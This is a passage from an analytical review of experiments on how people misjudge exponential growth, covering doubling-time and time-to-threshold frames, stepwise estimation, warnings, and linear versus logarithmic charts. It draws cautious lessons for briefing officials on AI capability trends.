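Many sources report growth only as a percentage. Schonger and Sele recommend converting it to an approximate doubling time with the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth rate. At 9% a day the rule gives 8 days, which is almost exactly right. They also suggest requiring lenders to disclose doubling times and the final amount due, because they doubt that disclosing an annual percentage rate is enough.

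The rule becomes less accurate as growth gets faster. At 26% a day it gives a doubling time of 2.8 days instead of 3.0, and over 30 days that small error raises a projection of one million cases to 1.8 million. The rule fails badly at the annual growth rates common in AI. A quantity that triples every year grows by 200% a year, so the rule gives a doubling time of 0.36 years, or 4.3 months, instead of the correct 7.6 months. A reader who relied on it would expect 47-fold growth over two years instead of ninefold. The revenue of the leading AI companies rose about 4.8-fold in 2025, which is also much too fast for the rule to work. A briefer should use the exact formula for AI trends and state the doubling time directly, because readers who have to convert the growth rate themselves could easily overreact.

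### Overshoot and other limits of the experiment

Schonger and Sele compare the frames mainly by the share of participants who underestimated growth. By this measure, someone who expected a million cases after ten days counts as unbiased, even though the stated rate would produce only about 9,800 cases by then, 6.7 doublings fewer. A frame could therefore score well just by raising everyone's estimates.

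The published figures give a rough range for how often this happened. Among participants who saw doubling times and estimated the time for fast growth, the median answer was 30 days and 21% gave a longer time. At least 29% must therefore have answered about 30 days. However, up to half could have given a shorter time, and some of those answers could have been much too short.

Two of the medians did exceed the correct answer. For slow growth, participants who saw doubling times gave a median of 15,000 cases instead of 13,105, an error of +0.2 doublings. Rounding may explain this error, because thirty days contain 3.75 eight-day doublings, and rounding up to four gives about 15,600 cases. Participants who saw growth rates and estimated the time gained by the measures gave a median of 60 days instead of 50, so at least half of them overstated the benefit by nearly a fifth or more. These errors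 are small compared with the −6.1 doublings in the worst frame, and an official planning for an epidemic might well prefer them to underestimates, but they still matter to anyone equally worried about underreaction and overreaction.

Schonger and Sele also chose convenient numbers. Three goes into 30 ten times, and ten doublings is almost exactly a thousandfold increase, which some people know by heart. Real trends are rarely so neat. A quantity that doubles every five months doubles 4.8 times in two years, and few people can work out 2 to the power of 4.8 in their heads. Only the slow-growth question in the experiment came close to this difficulty, and the median answer with doubling times overshot on that question. A briefer can avoid the problem by choosing a future date or a threshold that is a whole number of doublings away. This seems sensible, though the experiment did not compare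 whole with fractional doublings.

Everyone received the same fee, so participants had no financial reason to try hard. That is probably a minor weakness, because Christandl and Fetchenhauer found that paying for accuracy made no difference to estimates of economic growth.

Schonger and Sele took no later measurement, which is a more serious limitation. A minister who reads a briefing and makes a decision a month later has to rely on memory, and may have heard the same trend as a percentage in the meantime. Follow-up matters less if a frame only has to work while someone is reading. The researchers also didn't ask participants to make any decisions, so the experiment provides no evidence that better estimates led anyone to behave differently or support different policies.

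### What the participants' awareness shows

Most participants believed that the others had underestimated the growth, yet those who estimated cases made the same error. Medical Xpress' *Grasping exponential growth* (2020) concludes from this kind of finding that informing the public of the bias does little good. The Swiss data do not show this, because Schonger and Sele did not inform anyone of the bias. They asked participants about other people's answers after participants had given their own. Some may have thought of the bias only when they saw the question again, too late to apply it to their own answers.

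People can believe that others guess too low and still think their own answer is fine. Cordes and colleagues found this overconfidence in intuitive judgements of growth. Schonger and Sele compare the bias to an optical illusion, which persists even when the viewer recognises it. The comparison fits their data, but researchers can only learn whether a warning helps by giving one to some participants and withholding it from others.

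### Judging the benefit of slower growth

Policy questions are often about a change in the rate of growth. A government considering social distancing, for example, wants to know how many cases it would prevent, which requires estimating growth at two rates and subtracting. Participants in the Swiss experiment found this harder than estimating growth at either rate. When growth was stated as a rate, 94% underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent, and the median answer of 8,600 was too low by a factor of 115. Stating doubling times instead raised the median to 82,000, but that was still too low by a factor of 12, and 87% of participants still gave underestimates.

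Exponential growth bias accounts for only part of this error. A participant who expects 15,000 cases without the measures and 5,000 with them should say that the measures prevent 10,000 cases. Many gave a lower figure than their own estimates implied. Among participants who answered the question about the measures first, 66% of those who saw growth rates and 76% of those who saw doubling times did so.

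*Intuition and exponential growth* measures the gap by regressing each person's estimate of the benefit on the difference between their two growth estimates. The coefficient would be 1 if people simply subtracted, but it was 0.37 with growth rates and 0.14 with doubling times. The regression probably exaggerates the gap, because Schonger and Sele excluded anyone whose estimate of the benefit was at least as large as their estimate for fast growth. But the 66% and 76% come from a comparison without that exclusion, in which only about a fifth of participants gave a benefit larger than their own growth estimates implied.

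The coefficient was lower with doubling times because they raised people's estimates of fast growth a great deal but raised their estimates of the benefit of slowing it by less. Both estimates became more accurate, but they became less consistent with each other. If a briefer states a doubling time and leaves readers to work out what a longer one would achieve, readers may therefore still see little point in slowing growth.

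The order of the questions made a considerable difference. When participants estimated growth at both rates before they considered the measures, the coefficient rose to 0.69 with growth rates and 0.81 with doubling times. This suggests that a briefing should present the paths with and without the policy before the difference between them. Schonger and Sele point out that people rarely meet policy questions in that order.

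Describing the benefit as time gained makes the arithmetic much simpler. If d₁ is the doubling time without the measures and d₂ the doubling time with them, the time gained before a quantity goes from x₀ to X is

(d₂ − d₁) · log₂(X / x₀)

In the Swiss scenario, each of the ten doublings takes five days longer, so the country gains 50 days. This was also the median answer among participants who saw doubling times. A similar calculation for AI could show how long a measure that slowed progress would delay a given level of capability. If the measure lengthened the doubling time of time horizons from six months to twelve, the best model would take five years instead of two and a half to go from a 2-hour horizon to a 64-hour one. We can only infer from the epidemic result that such a calculation would help policymakers, and nobody can be sure how much a given policy would change the doubling time.

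### Falling series and the duckweed pond

Long before the pandemic, Timmers and Wagenaar wanted a way to present growth that "the average man in the street" could follow. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, they tried inverting the quantity. Population growth can be shown as a falling number of square miles per person, and rising prices as a shrinking amount of petrol for one dollar. Their example of a rising index goes 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 from 1971 to 1975 and reaches 22,026 in 1980. Its mirror image starts at 22,026, falls to 403 by 1975 and ends at 3. Many people find it much easier to believe that the falling series ends at 3 than that the rising one reaches 22,026.

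In the experiment, 35 students in Utrecht saw 21 falling series and had 30 seconds for each. Some predicted the value for 1980. The median participant in this group took account of 54 to 65% of the exponent, compared with about 20% for rising series in the 1975 experiment. Hamann has since questioned the 1975 numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar attribute the improvement to the narrower range of possible answers. A falling series has already made most of its drop by the time people see it, and it cannot go below zero, so even a poor guess is fairly close. With a rising series, the correct answer is far above any value the participants have seen.

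The other students estimated the year each series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always 1980. They perceived the change more accurately than the first group's answers would have predicted, and at the 75th percentile their answers were only zero to two years late. This is early support for asking about a date, from different researchers, a different country and a different kind of problem. But the evidence comes from fewer than 35 people and only falling series, so it cannot show that asking for a date works for a rising quantity.

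A second experiment showed 27 students pairs of curves that would reach the edge of a graph at the same moment. One curve started flat and became steeper, and the other started steep and flattened out. In 67% of the judgements, students expected the flattening curve to arrive first. Even when asked about time, then, they tended to expect the accelerating curve to arrive too late. The effect was large for fast growth and disappeared for slow growth.

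The pond-and-duckweed problem is also about time. Suppose that duckweed doubles every day and will cover a whole pond on day 30. It covers half the pond on day 29 and about 3% on day 25, when the owner might reasonably see no hurry. Wagenaar and Timmers based three experiments on this problem and published them in 1979. According to Zhang, McDougle and Leonard, in *Thinking about doing*, people watched duckweed spread over a pond, predicted how long it would take to cover the rest, and misjudged the time much as others misjudge a series of numbers.

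Unlike the people watching the pond, most participants in the Swiss experiment got the time right, probably because they knew the growth rate. The people watching the pond had to work it out from what they saw, and Wagenaar and Timmers had already concluded that people mostly go wrong at that stage. Asking for a date seems to help people who know how fast something is growing, but people who don't know still have to estimate the rate.

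Showing people more data points does not help them either. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, 128 psychology students in Leiden saw the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. When the numbers covered the same five years, predictions based on three numbers were about three times as high as those based on seven, and therefore closer to the truth. Wagenaar and Timmers mention seeing the same effect with growth that was not shown as numbers. Fewer data points made the students more willing to give large numbers, but no more sensitive to how fast the series was growing. A long list of past measurements is therefore a poor substitute for stating the doubling time.

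### Hospital beds and other capacity limits

The questions in Schonger and Sele's Swiss experiment mentioned only a million cases, a round number that didn't represent hospital capacity or any other limit. The experiment therefore tested the time-to-threshold frame, and we don't yet know whether people are equally good at estimating a time to capacity. It is sometimes cited as if it had been about hospitals. Analytik News, for example, explains the time gained by the measures as the days "until hospitals are overloaded, or until there is a vaccine".

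A hospital question is probably harder, because to estimate when the beds will run out, people need to know how many patients are already there, what share of new cases will need a bed, and how long each patient will stay. A briefer can help by stating how many times current demand can double before the hospital is full. If patients occupy 250 of 1,000 beds and the number of patients doubles every week, the hospital is full in two weeks. A real limit might also make people take the answer more seriously, which would be welcome if the projection is sound but could do harm otherwise. Of these experiments, the pond one comes closest to testing capacity, and people did badly on it, though they also weren't told the growth rate.

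The epidemiologist Kucharski already explains growth in a similar way in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, arguing from the mathematics. He describes an outbreak that has just gone from 500 to 1,000 cases in a week. On an ordinary scale 8,000 cases still looks a long way off, but it is only three more doublings, or three weeks, away. His example combines a doubling time with the time to a threshold, as did the best of the four frames in the Swiss experiment.

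### The missing replication

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison of the four frames. The two papers by Schonger and Sele share one set of answers, and *Intuition and exponential growth* reanalyses only those from participants who estimated numbers of cases. *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020) reports a randomised experiment on forecasts of Covid-19 cases, but it tests other remedies, such as predicting in several short steps and getting feedback on past errors. The Utrecht result for falling series supports asking about time, as the Swiss result does, but the pond result shows that the benefit has limits.

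The evidence for using the doubling-time frame on its own comes from one well-designed experiment, which tested students on one disease scenario with two growth rates. The effect was large, the reasons for it are plausible, and the frame is easy to use. I expect the effect to appear in other settings, but briefing writers should not promise that the frame will remove two thirds of the error.

### Applying the two frames to AI

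METR reports the growth of time horizons as a doubling time, so briefers on AI can use this frame without conversion. For a 2-hour horizon, a sentence that combines both frames might read: "The time horizon is 2 hours and doubles every six months, so if that continues, it will reach 32 hours in two years, after four doublings." Readers can easily check the arithmetic. None of the experiments used AI trends or tested such a sentence on policymakers, so its benefit for them is an inference.

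A time horizon has no capacity limit to serve as a threshold, so the briefer has to choose one. "A full working week" makes the date easy to remember, but also easy to misread as a promise that the model will reliably do a week's work. Giving a date can also make reaching an arbitrary level sound like a significant event. The briefer should therefore choose a threshold that bears on the decision at hand and state the success rate alongside it.

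Asking people for a date without giving them a rate may achieve very little. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts may have given late dates for an 8-hour horizon because they expected growth to slow, and rewording the question would not change that expectation. The Swiss participants, by contrast, knew the rate and could assume that it would continue. Any date calculated for AI is at least as uncertain as the doubling time used to calculate it.

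## Warning people and having them estimate in steps

Readers given a doubling time still have to calculate the growth themselves, and most of the Swiss participants who used one to estimate case numbers under fast growth guessed too low. A briefer can try to reduce the remaining error by warning readers that people underestimate this kind of growth, or by asking them to write down the value after each doubling before they give a final answer. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues tested both methods on members of the American public in March 2020. They also asked whether people who received this help became more supportive of social distancing.

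### A three-sentence warning

In the warning experiment, participants guessed the total number of coronavirus cases in the United States from 17 to 23 March, dates that had already passed. A randomly chosen group first read, in three sentences, that many people forget that the virus spreads faster each day, that many wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, and that the number of American patients was doubling every three days. The control group guessed without reading this warning.

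The warning changed participants' guesses (p = 0.003), mainly by making the average curve bend upwards more (p = 0.001), as an exponential curve should. The overall slope did not clearly differ between the groups (p = 0.104), and the warning corrected only part of the error. Participants who read it also supported social distancing more than the control group did (p = 0.019). A p value measures how surprising a difference would be if the warning had no effect, so these figures don't show how large the changes were.

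The experiment by Lammers and colleagues provides little evidence about warnings alone, because the third sentence gave the doubling time, which the control group never saw. Doubling times greatly improved the Swiss estimates without any warning, so that sentence could account for the whole effect. Separating the effects of the warning and the doubling time would require four groups, which would read one, the other, both or neither.

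How accurately people guess last week's cases also depends partly on whether they have followed the news. In the study without a remedy, conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's early remarks about how few cases there were. People who have the facts wrong need correct information, and the warning included the most important fact.

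A warning without a number seems unlikely to help much. Awareness of the bias did not protect the Swiss participants who estimated case numbers, and *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes the evidence on teaching people about the bias as mixed. Without a number, readers also don't know how far to raise their estimates, so some might overshoot.

### Five steps instead of one

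The stepwise experiment was a cleaner test. All participants were told the current number of American cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. The control group gave a single answer, while the other group first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. The stepwise group's final estimates were on average 173% higher (p < 0.0001), which is 2.7 times as high, or 1.4 doublings more on a question that covered five. Both groups knew the doubling time, so the difference must have come from the steps, although writing five numbers may also have made people spend longer on the question.

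Suppose a newsletter has 300 subscribers and the number doubles every three months. The table shows the correct steps to month 15 and two ways a reader might mistakenly add instead of doubling. In one, the reader adds the original 300 at each step. In the other, the reader doubles twice and then keeps adding the last increase, 600.

| Month | Doubling | Adding 300 | Doubling twice, then adding 600 |
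|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 12 | 4,800 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 15 | 9,600 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Final error in doublings | 0 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

The first step is the same in every column, so a briefer who checks only that step will miss both mistakes. It is better to divide each number by the one before it. The result should always be 2, but for the reader who adds 300 it falls from 2 to 1.5, then 1.33, 1.25 and 1.2. A third mistake is to count the starting value as the first step, which gives 4,800, one doubling too low. The briefer can't see any of these mistakes being made if the reader writes down only a final answer.

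The steps have to match the doubling time. If the newsletter's readers estimated every two months instead of every three, they would have to multiply by 1.59 each time, which is hardly easier than the original problem. Lammers and colleagues spaced the estimates three days apart to match the doubling time, so their result doesn't support breaking a forecast into arbitrary intervals.

In *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, Banerjee and Majumdar found that predicting in steps reduced the bias compared with no help, but that giving people feedback or a forecast range from a statistical model reduced it significantly more.

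### Whether the higher estimates were more accurate

A 173% increase is an improvement only if the original estimates were too low and the new ones were not too high. Five doublings multiply a quantity by 32, so the stepwise group's average would be exactly right only if the control group's average was 11.7 times the starting value. If the control average was lower than that, the stepwise average was still too low, and if it was higher, the stepwise average was too high. For example, a control group that added the starting value every three days instead of doubling would have reached 6 times the starting value. An answer 173% higher would be about 16 times the starting value, which is still one doubling too low.

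The average itself is doubtful. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Sebastian Jäckle and Felix Ettensperger reanalysed the data and noticed that the answers varied as much at the first step as at the last, when they should have spread out as the numbers grew. Many participants had apparently given absurdly high numbers from the start, and Jäckle and Ettensperger think that 10 to 15% had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Such answers push the average up, so the published 173% cannot show how much the steps helped a typical participant or how many people overshot.

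Jäckle and Ettensperger then ran their own version in November 2020 with 124 German students, 61 of whom received help. All of them read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 three days later, and they estimated the number on 9 April without a calculator. The estimates of the students who received help were 142% higher on average, or 1.3 doublings. Their answers spread out steadily from step to step, as they should, so careless answers probably distorted this average less. The students as a whole still showed a clear bias. Jäckle and Ettensperger describe the highest estimates as closest to exponential growth, which suggests that the help mostly moved people towards the correct answer and not past it.

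However, the students who received help in this version also read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, while the control group had to work that out from the two figures. Jäckle and Ettensperger concede that this hint could explain part of the effect, but argue that by November nearly everyone had heard that the virus spreads exponentially. That is a weak defence, since their own results show that people can know the term and still be unable to apply it. Only the American experiment tests the steps alone, and its data are less reliable.

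A correct answer would still have overestimated the epidemic's growth. Five doublings from 50,000 give 1.6 million infections on 9 April. Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, put the American total a week later at 183.5 confirmed cases per 100,000 people, or about 600,000. As a forecast, the correct answer was therefore at least 1.4 doublings too high. Growth had slowed, perhaps partly because of the measures that better estimates were meant to build support for. Anyone using steps to estimate a trend whose rate may change should call the result "what happens if this continues", because readers can easily mistake five carefully written numbers for a prediction.

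### From a better estimate to support for a policy

Participants who estimated in steps supported social distancing and a lockdown more than those who gave one answer (p = 0.024). Lammers and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, a test of whether the effect on estimates could statistically explain the effect on support, and found that it could (p = 0.011). This is consistent with people supporting distancing because they understood how quickly infections would grow, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers assigned the steps at random but not the estimates. Writing down a series of rapidly growing numbers might have increased support by alarming people, even without changing their estimates.

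The German students rated their approval of each of four measures on a ten-point scale. Those who received help rated contact restrictions about 0.8 points higher (p = 0.037 in a t-test), and in a regression with other likely influences, such as gender and political views, the help had the largest standardised effect. It had no significant effect on approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or partly remote schooling. Jäckle and Ettensperger suggest that everyone can see how fewer contacts slow an epidemic, while masks were widely accepted anyway. That is plausible, but the one significant result could also be due to chance. If the help had affected none of the four measures and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be nearly one in five.

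A larger follow-up did not find the effect on attitudes. In *Attitudes toward Coronavirus Protection Measures among German School Students*, Jäckle and Waldvogel (2022) gave a similar task to 563 pupils after more than two years of the pandemic. The help again reduced their bias, but it made no significant difference to their approval of contact restrictions (p = 0.60), compulsory masks, testing or vaccination, or to their own willingness to take precautions such as reducing private contacts (p = 0.71). By then most pupils had probably made up their minds. The study is more than four times as large as the one with university students, so it deserves at least as much weight.

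### Understanding, worry and behaviour

None of these experiments observed what people did afterwards. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, came closer by asking 334 online workers in 43 countries about their precautions over the past week. Participants also saw three weekly case totals from real but unnamed countries other than their own and predicted the next two, earning a bonus for answers within 5% of the truth. For outbreaks at a later phase, the median prediction for the fifth week was 18,000 cases, while the true average was 55,934, an error of −1.6 doublings. For early outbreaks, the median prediction was 1,081 and the true average was 9,189, an error of −3.1 doublings, but a few extreme answers made the mean prediction too high.

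People with a larger bias reported taking fewer precautions, found it more acceptable to break safety rules and were more satisfied with their government's response. They stayed at home less and avoided gatherings less, though they wore masks more. (The paper's abstract states the link with precautions the wrong way round.) Banerjee and colleagues note that they did not design the study to show causation. People who follow the news closely may both predict better and take more care.

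Earlier attempts to correct the bias by instruction had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that the American remedies worked because a personal threat that dominated the news made people readier to understand exponential growth. They cite an earlier finding that Israelis who had lived through very high inflation were more open to such help. If they are right, the remedies may do less for AI trends, which few officials experience so directly. But Banerjee and colleagues found a larger bias among people in countries with at least 1,000 detected cases than in countries with fewer than 100, so living through fast growth evidently doesn't teach people to predict it. It could still make them more receptive to help, but nobody has tested this by giving the same help on a threatening subject and a neutral one.

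The survey by Podkul and colleagues gives the strongest reason to doubt that understanding growth leads to action. In April and May 2020, they asked people in four countries how long an infection would take to reach all one million inhabitants of a city if one person infected two others on the first day and each infected person then infected two more a day. They counted "three weeks" as correct, which is right only if each person stops infecting others after a day. The wording also allows everyone infected to keep infecting two people a day, in which case the total triples daily and reaches a million in 13 days. Most people answered four weeks or longer, which is too long on either reading.

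In Chile, China and Italy, respondents also rated how likely they were to take precautions without being ordered to. The last two columns show differences in their willingness to avoid crowds, on a scale from 0 to 100, adjusted for other characteristics.

| Country | Respondents | Answered three weeks | Answered four weeks or longer | Three weeks compared with two months | Above-median fear compared with the rest |
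|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 991 | 14.0% | 79.5% | +2.3 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) |
| China | 1,500 | 17.5% | 72.1% | −2.9 | +2.3 |
| Italy | 775 | 22.1% | 69.1% | +1.5 (not significant) | +6.0 |
| United States | 3,614 | 13.3% | 79.2% | not asked | not asked |

In Italy, frightened respondents were also 11 points more willing to wear a mask, while understanding growth made no clear difference to any precaution. In China, people who answered "three weeks" were less willing to take all four precautions than people who answered "two months". People who answered a year or more were mostly less willing too. Neither understanding nor fear clearly mattered in Chile, where average willingness to avoid crowds was already 90 out of 100.

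The American results differ. The survey there asked about policy, and people who answered "three weeks" had about twice the odds of worrying that the government would lift restrictions too soon, compared with people who answered "two months". Worry about catching the virus multiplied those odds by 3.7. Podkul and colleagues consider the effect of understanding small and conclude that campaigns should appeal to emotion, without exaggerating, rather than explain growth. Their American data suggest, more narrowly, that understanding growth may affect which policies people support even where it does little to change their own behaviour. That would also fit the support for distancing that Lammers and colleagues found among Americans.

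The case for appealing to fear also rests on a correlation, since the survey did not test whether making people more afraid changed what they did. Worry and understanding may be harder to separate than the survey implies. Fetzer, Hensel and colleagues found in *Coronavirus Perceptions and Economic Anxiety* that beliefs about the risks of the virus affected people's anxiety about the economy. People's ideas of how a disease spreads also shaped this anxiety, and those ideas understated its growth. Banerjee and Majumdar report that reducing the bias also reduced risky investment. Correcting an estimate can therefore affect other judgements, including ones the briefer did not mean to influence.

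This evidence applies to AI briefings only by analogy, and it supports modest expectations. Stepwise estimation will probably raise officials' estimates of where a stated trend leads. It is much less likely to produce support for a particular policy, especially where the connection between the trend and the policy is less obvious than the one between contacts and infections. Fear can increase support without making anyone's estimate more accurate, so a briefer who adds alarm to prompt action risks causing overreaction.

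Officials who estimate an AI model's time horizon one doubling at a time can note at each step whether they still expect growth to continue at that rate, and why. A single projection lacks this safeguard. The notes would let the briefer tell whether a low estimate came from adding instead of doubling or from expecting growth to slow, though no experiment has tested this.

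## Choosing between a linear and a logarithmic chart

Equal distances on a chart's vertical axis represent equal amounts if the axis is linear and equal multiples if it is logarithmic, so exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Several teams have tested which axis helps people judge exponential growth. Their conclusions seem to conflict, mostly because they gave participants different tasks.

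### The same series on two axes

Suppose an online archive has 100 recordings and doubles in size every year. The table gives the height of each point on two charts, both 16 centimetres tall. The linear axis runs from 0 to 3,200 recordings and the logarithmic one from 100 to 3,200.

| Year | Recordings | Height on the linear chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.5 cm | 0 cm |
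| 1 | 200 | 1 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 2 | 400 | 2 cm | 6.4 cm |
| 3 | 800 | 4 cm | 9.6 cm |
| 4 | 1,600 | 8 cm | 12.8 cm |
| 5 | 3,200 | 16 cm | 16 cm |

The linear chart makes amounts easy to judge. The line gains half its height in the last year, when half of all the recordings arrived. But it is much harder to see that the archive was growing just as fast, in percentage terms, at the start. The line climbs only 3.5 centimetres in the first three years, so someone looking at it then might think little was happening.

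On the logarithmic chart, the line climbs 3.2 centimetres every year. Readers can see that the growth rate is constant, and a slowdown would show as a bend. But the same distance represents 100 recordings in the first year and 1,600 in the fifth, so anyone who judges amounts by distance will be badly wrong.

The choice matters just as much when a chart compares two series. If a second archive follows the same path two years later, it has 800 recordings in year 5. On the linear chart its line reaches only 4 centimetres, so the archive looks small and slow-growing. On the logarithmic chart its line runs parallel to the first, so readers can easily see that both archives grow at the same rate.

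Values between the labels of a logarithmic axis are easy to misread. A point that lies a fraction f of the way from label a to label b has the value

a · (b / a)^f

On a logarithmic axis, the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 is 316, but someone who reads the axis as linear will say 550, which is 0.8 doublings too high. This mistake always makes the answer too high, by up to 86% if each label is ten times the one below it, but by at most 6% if each label is twice the one below it.

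### Five questions about one chart

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that earlier experiments had produced conflicting results because linear and logarithmic axes mislead people on different tasks. They recruited 99 students at two universities in Vilnius, about half studying foreign languages and the rest computer science. They excluded four who had finished too quickly, leaving 95 for the analysis.

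Each student saw a chart of invented daily Covid-19 cases in three countries. Spain had a large early outbreak, the Czech Republic had a large one that began later, and Finland had a small one. The researchers randomly assigned students to a chart with a linear axis, labelled every 200 cases up to 1,000, or a logarithmic axis, labelled at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 with unlabelled ticks in between. All students answered the same five questions.

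| Question | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% correct | 42% correct |
| In which of two periods did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% correct | 42% correct |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% correct | 54% correct |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% correct | 96% correct |
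| How many new cases will the Czech Republic have on day 10? | too low on average | too high on average |

The mistakes on the logarithmic chart were consistent with reading its axis as linear. Spain's point for day 6 lay halfway between 100 and 1,000, and many students chose 500 from the four possible answers instead of the correct 300. When asked about the two periods, 52% said that cases had risen equally in both, presumably because the line had climbed the same distance.

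The question about the Czech Republic's likely path produced the opposite result. On the logarithmic axis, students only had to notice that the Czech line was as steep as Spain's, while on the linear axis the Czech outbreak still looked small, like Finland's. The question had only two possible answers, so 60% correct is hardly better than guessing.

"Like Spain" was the correct answer because the researchers designed the data that way. Parallel lines on a logarithmic chart show that two quantities have grown at the same rate so far, but one may still level off. The habit that helped students here would lead them to overestimate a trend that was about to slow down.

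The correct answer to the numerical forecast was 640 cases. On the linear axis, language students answered 282 on average and science students 414, or roughly 350 overall. The published regression implies an average of about 1,100 on the logarithmic axis. The linear average is 0.9 doublings too low and the logarithmic average is 0.8 too high, so the forecasts were poor on both axes. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues argue that overestimating is often better than underestimating, for example in an epidemic. Their argument is weaker for a briefing that might cause overreaction.

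Misreading the axis explains only part of the overestimate. A student who continued the line to the right height but read the axis as linear would have answered about 825. Either some students must have drawn the line too steeply, or a few very high answers must have raised the average.

Training in mathematics made no clear difference to the answers. Science students rated their mathematical ability higher than language students did, felt more confident and found the questions easier. Yet in the group with the logarithmic axis, 62% of science students chose 500 for Spain's cases, compared with 31% of language students, a difference that was not statistically significant.

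### A two-slide explanation

The students then read two slides about their chart. Those with the logarithmic axis read that each main label was ten times the one before and that the smaller ticks were unevenly spaced. Those with the linear axis read that outbreaks can differ in size and timing, and were encouraged to compare the three lines. Everyone then saw the data again on a chart with more labels and gridlines, and could keep or change their answers.

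On the linear axis, the share who chose the right path for the Czech Republic rose from 61% to 93%, with similar gains in both groups. The table shows the results for the other questions that had caused difficulty.

| Question and axis | Science students, before and after | Language students, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's cases on day 6, logarithmic | 35% → 89% | 50% → 58% |
| Comparing two periods, logarithmic | 42% → 96% | 42% → 73% |
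| Change in the gap, logarithmic | 58% → 89% | 50% → 54% |
| Average Czech forecast, linear (correct: 640) | 414 → 615 | 282 → 406 |

Science students gained far more than language students on most of these questions. On the logarithmic axis, language students clearly improved only at comparing the two periods. Explaining the axis to a mixed audience may therefore help people who are already comfortable with mathematics but do little for the others.

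It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanation. The students answered the same questions twice in one sitting, and no group answered twice without seeing the slides, so practice may have helped. Inviting students to change an answer may have suggested that the first one was wrong, and with two options they had only one other answer to choose. The extra labels could have improved the readings even without the slides. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues wonder whether the slides taught anything or just made students look more carefully, and they propose testing them against an instruction to pay attention. They ran no later test, so nobody knows how long the gains last.

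### Why the experiments disagree

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment most favourable to the logarithmic axis. In April 2020, 122 volunteers saw 20 charts of the first 20 days of an invented outbreak and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The growth rate averaged between 31% and 38% a day and fell gradually, and the curves had no random scatter. Every participant saw both linear and logarithmic axes, some with a maximum of 1,000 cases and others with 10,000.

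Participants usually guessed too low, but their estimates on the logarithmic axis were close to correct for the slowest outbreak and clearly better than on the linear axis for the two slowest. For the faster outbreaks, estimates on the linear axis were worst when it ran up to 10,000, which squeezed the early growth into the bottom of the chart. Changing the axis maximum did not affect estimates on the logarithmic axis.

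*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion using a much larger sample of about 2,000 Americans. Participants saw the actual total of American Covid-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. When asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more, 84% answered correctly with the linear axis and 41% with the logarithmic one. For a similar question about an invented infection, the published regression implies an even larger gap, roughly 92% against 10%.

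Both questions are about amounts, so the result agrees with the one from Vilnius. The forecasts seem to contradict it more, but compounding hardly mattered for them, because deaths rose by only 39% in the week they covered, less than half a doubling. The average forecast for total deaths at the end of that week was 63,429 on the linear axis and 71,250 on the logarithmic one, and the true figure was 54,256. Both averages were too high, the opposite of exponential growth bias. Even on the linear axis, about half of the forecasts fell outside the range that the researchers considered reasonable.

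The labels on the logarithmic axis may explain much of the difference between the two averages. A reader of *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), Romano and colleagues' summary of their findings, pointed out that the axis had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. Someone who extended the line correctly but read the space between those labels as linear would have answered about 76,000. Romano and colleagues replied that they could not rule out better results with other questions or a different logarithmic chart.

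Random scatter in the data also changes the result. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots, either by pointing to a place on the chart or by giving a number. They consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth with both methods, so difficulty reading numbers off an axis cannot be the whole cause.

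Their model suggests that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential curve for a quadratic one, which rises more gently. The series 1, 2, 4 continues 8, 16, 32 if it is exponential but 7, 11, 16 if it is quadratic. Someone who makes this mistake therefore predicts half the correct value three steps later.

In this experiment, a logarithmic axis, a smooth curve and greater mathematical knowledge each reduced the underestimation of growth, but Melnik-Leroy and colleagues note that people overestimated growth when a logarithmic axis was combined with a smooth curve. They also used smooth curves in their own study, which may help explain their students' high forecasts. Measurements of AI progress are noisy, so a logarithmic axis might improve forecasts of AI without causing the same overestimation, but nobody has tested this.

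The best evidence that the right axis depends on the task comes from three tasks at the University of Nebraska, because the same people did all three. In the first, reported in *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) showed 311 participants sets of 20 small charts and asked which one differed most from the rest. Participants found the odd one out in 65% of trials on the logarithmic axis and 47% on the linear one. The linear axis was better only when a moderately curved line had to stand out among nearly straight ones.

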